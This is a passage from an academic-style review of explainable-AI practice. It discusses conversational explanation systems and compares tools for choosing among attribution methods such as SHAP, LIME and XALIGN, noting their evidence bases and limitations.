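A feature attribution takes the model, the case and perhaps a baseline as inputs, but not a question such as "would this patient still be high risk if she had never smoked?" Lakkaraju and colleagues illustrate what a conversation could add with a model of lung cancer risk. A user asks why the model rated a group of older women as high risk, and sees that smoking and living in a large city mattered most. When the user is surprised about the city, the system changes that feature and reports that the prediction changes for 4 of the 15 women. The system can answer the follow-up because it runs the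 model again, which another attribution chart would not do.

Seventeen of the 26 wanted such a system to decide which explanation method to run. This fits the advice to choose a method based on the question, with the user asking the question and the software choosing the method. This arrangement could suit people who understand few of the methods. But the software would need rules for matching questions to methods, and researchers still disagree about some of those matches, such as when to use each version of SHAP.

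The interviewees were describing what they wanted from a system they had not used, and the interviews don't show whether people would ask precise questions if they could. A gradient, a SHAP chart or a counterfactual could each answer "Why did you make this decision?", one of the paper's example questions. Language models have since made the conversational part much easier to build, but a useful system would still have to find out which kind of answer the user wanted.

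### Tools for choosing a method

Other researchers have built aids for choosing a method. Retzlaff, Angerschmid and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc vs ante-hoc explanations*, drew up a decision tree for choosing among six common tools, based on a literature survey and interviews with five experienced data scientists. *A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) presents software that narrows a list of 113 methods and ranks the rest. Reis, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025), in *A context-aware decision support system for selecting explainable artificial intelligence methods*, had a company's staff rate the explanations. XALIGN, the side-by-side display by Kathirgamanathan and colleagues, leaves the user to judge.

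| Tool | Basis for the choice | Does the user state a question? | Evidence from practitioners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree (Retzlaff and colleagues) | trade-offs between six tools | not the stated basis | five interviews that informed the design |
| Multi-criteria software | data, model and scope, then weighted scores | partly, through the filters | example uses, no evidence of adoption |
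| Rating system (Reis and colleagues) | users' trust and satisfaction | partly, through stakeholders' needs | a trial at one company |
| XALIGN | comparison with domain knowledge | no | one session with each of three experts |

None of this evidence shows that practitioners have adopted a tool in their routine work.

Users of the multi-criteria software first enter the type of data and model, and whether they want to understand one prediction or the whole model. That last choice partly specifies what the user wants to know, but it can't separate LIME from KernelSHAP, because both explain single predictions of any model. Users then upload each candidate method's results on measures of their choice and weight the measures by importance. The software combines the results of ten ranking procedures into a final ranking.

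One demonstration ranked explanation methods for an image classifier by people's ratings of how understandable, useful, trustworthy, informative and satisfying they found the explanations. LIME came first in 98.5 percent of the tests that varied the weights, so the ranking is stable, but none of the five ratings measures faithfulness or whether the method calculated what the user wanted to know. eXplego, an older tool that the paper describes, comes closer to matching the method to the user's question. Users answer two to five questions, including what type of explanation they want, and the tool recommends one of 13 methods for tabular data.

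Reis and colleagues tested their system with real users on a real supply-chain task at an automotive electronics company, which is an advantage over most such work. They adjusted the ratings for each user's expertise. The fraud experiments give a reason to doubt such ratings, though, because the analysts became more confident and rated the information more highly without making better decisions. A company that selects the most trusted explanation should also check whether it helps people do the task.

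XALIGN is the only one of the four designed to bring out disagreement, and its users are supposed to resolve contradictions with domain knowledge. On the German Credit data, TreeSHAP linked the youngest applicants to higher risk and several older groups to lower risk, while KernelSHAP showed almost no effect beyond the youngest. Both methods estimate Shapley values, so the conflict probably comes from their settings or sampling. Knowledge about borrowers would not reveal which, but users might find out by comparing the baselines and rerunning KernelSHAP with a larger sample, as Sarpong and Commey's protocol recommends.

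XALIGN also compares attributions with the number of rules in the model that use each feature. A feature can appear in many rules that apply to few people, so the two can differ without either being wrong. All three experts who tried the tool strongly agreed that they would use it on other datasets, but only one agreed that they understood why the model made its prediction.
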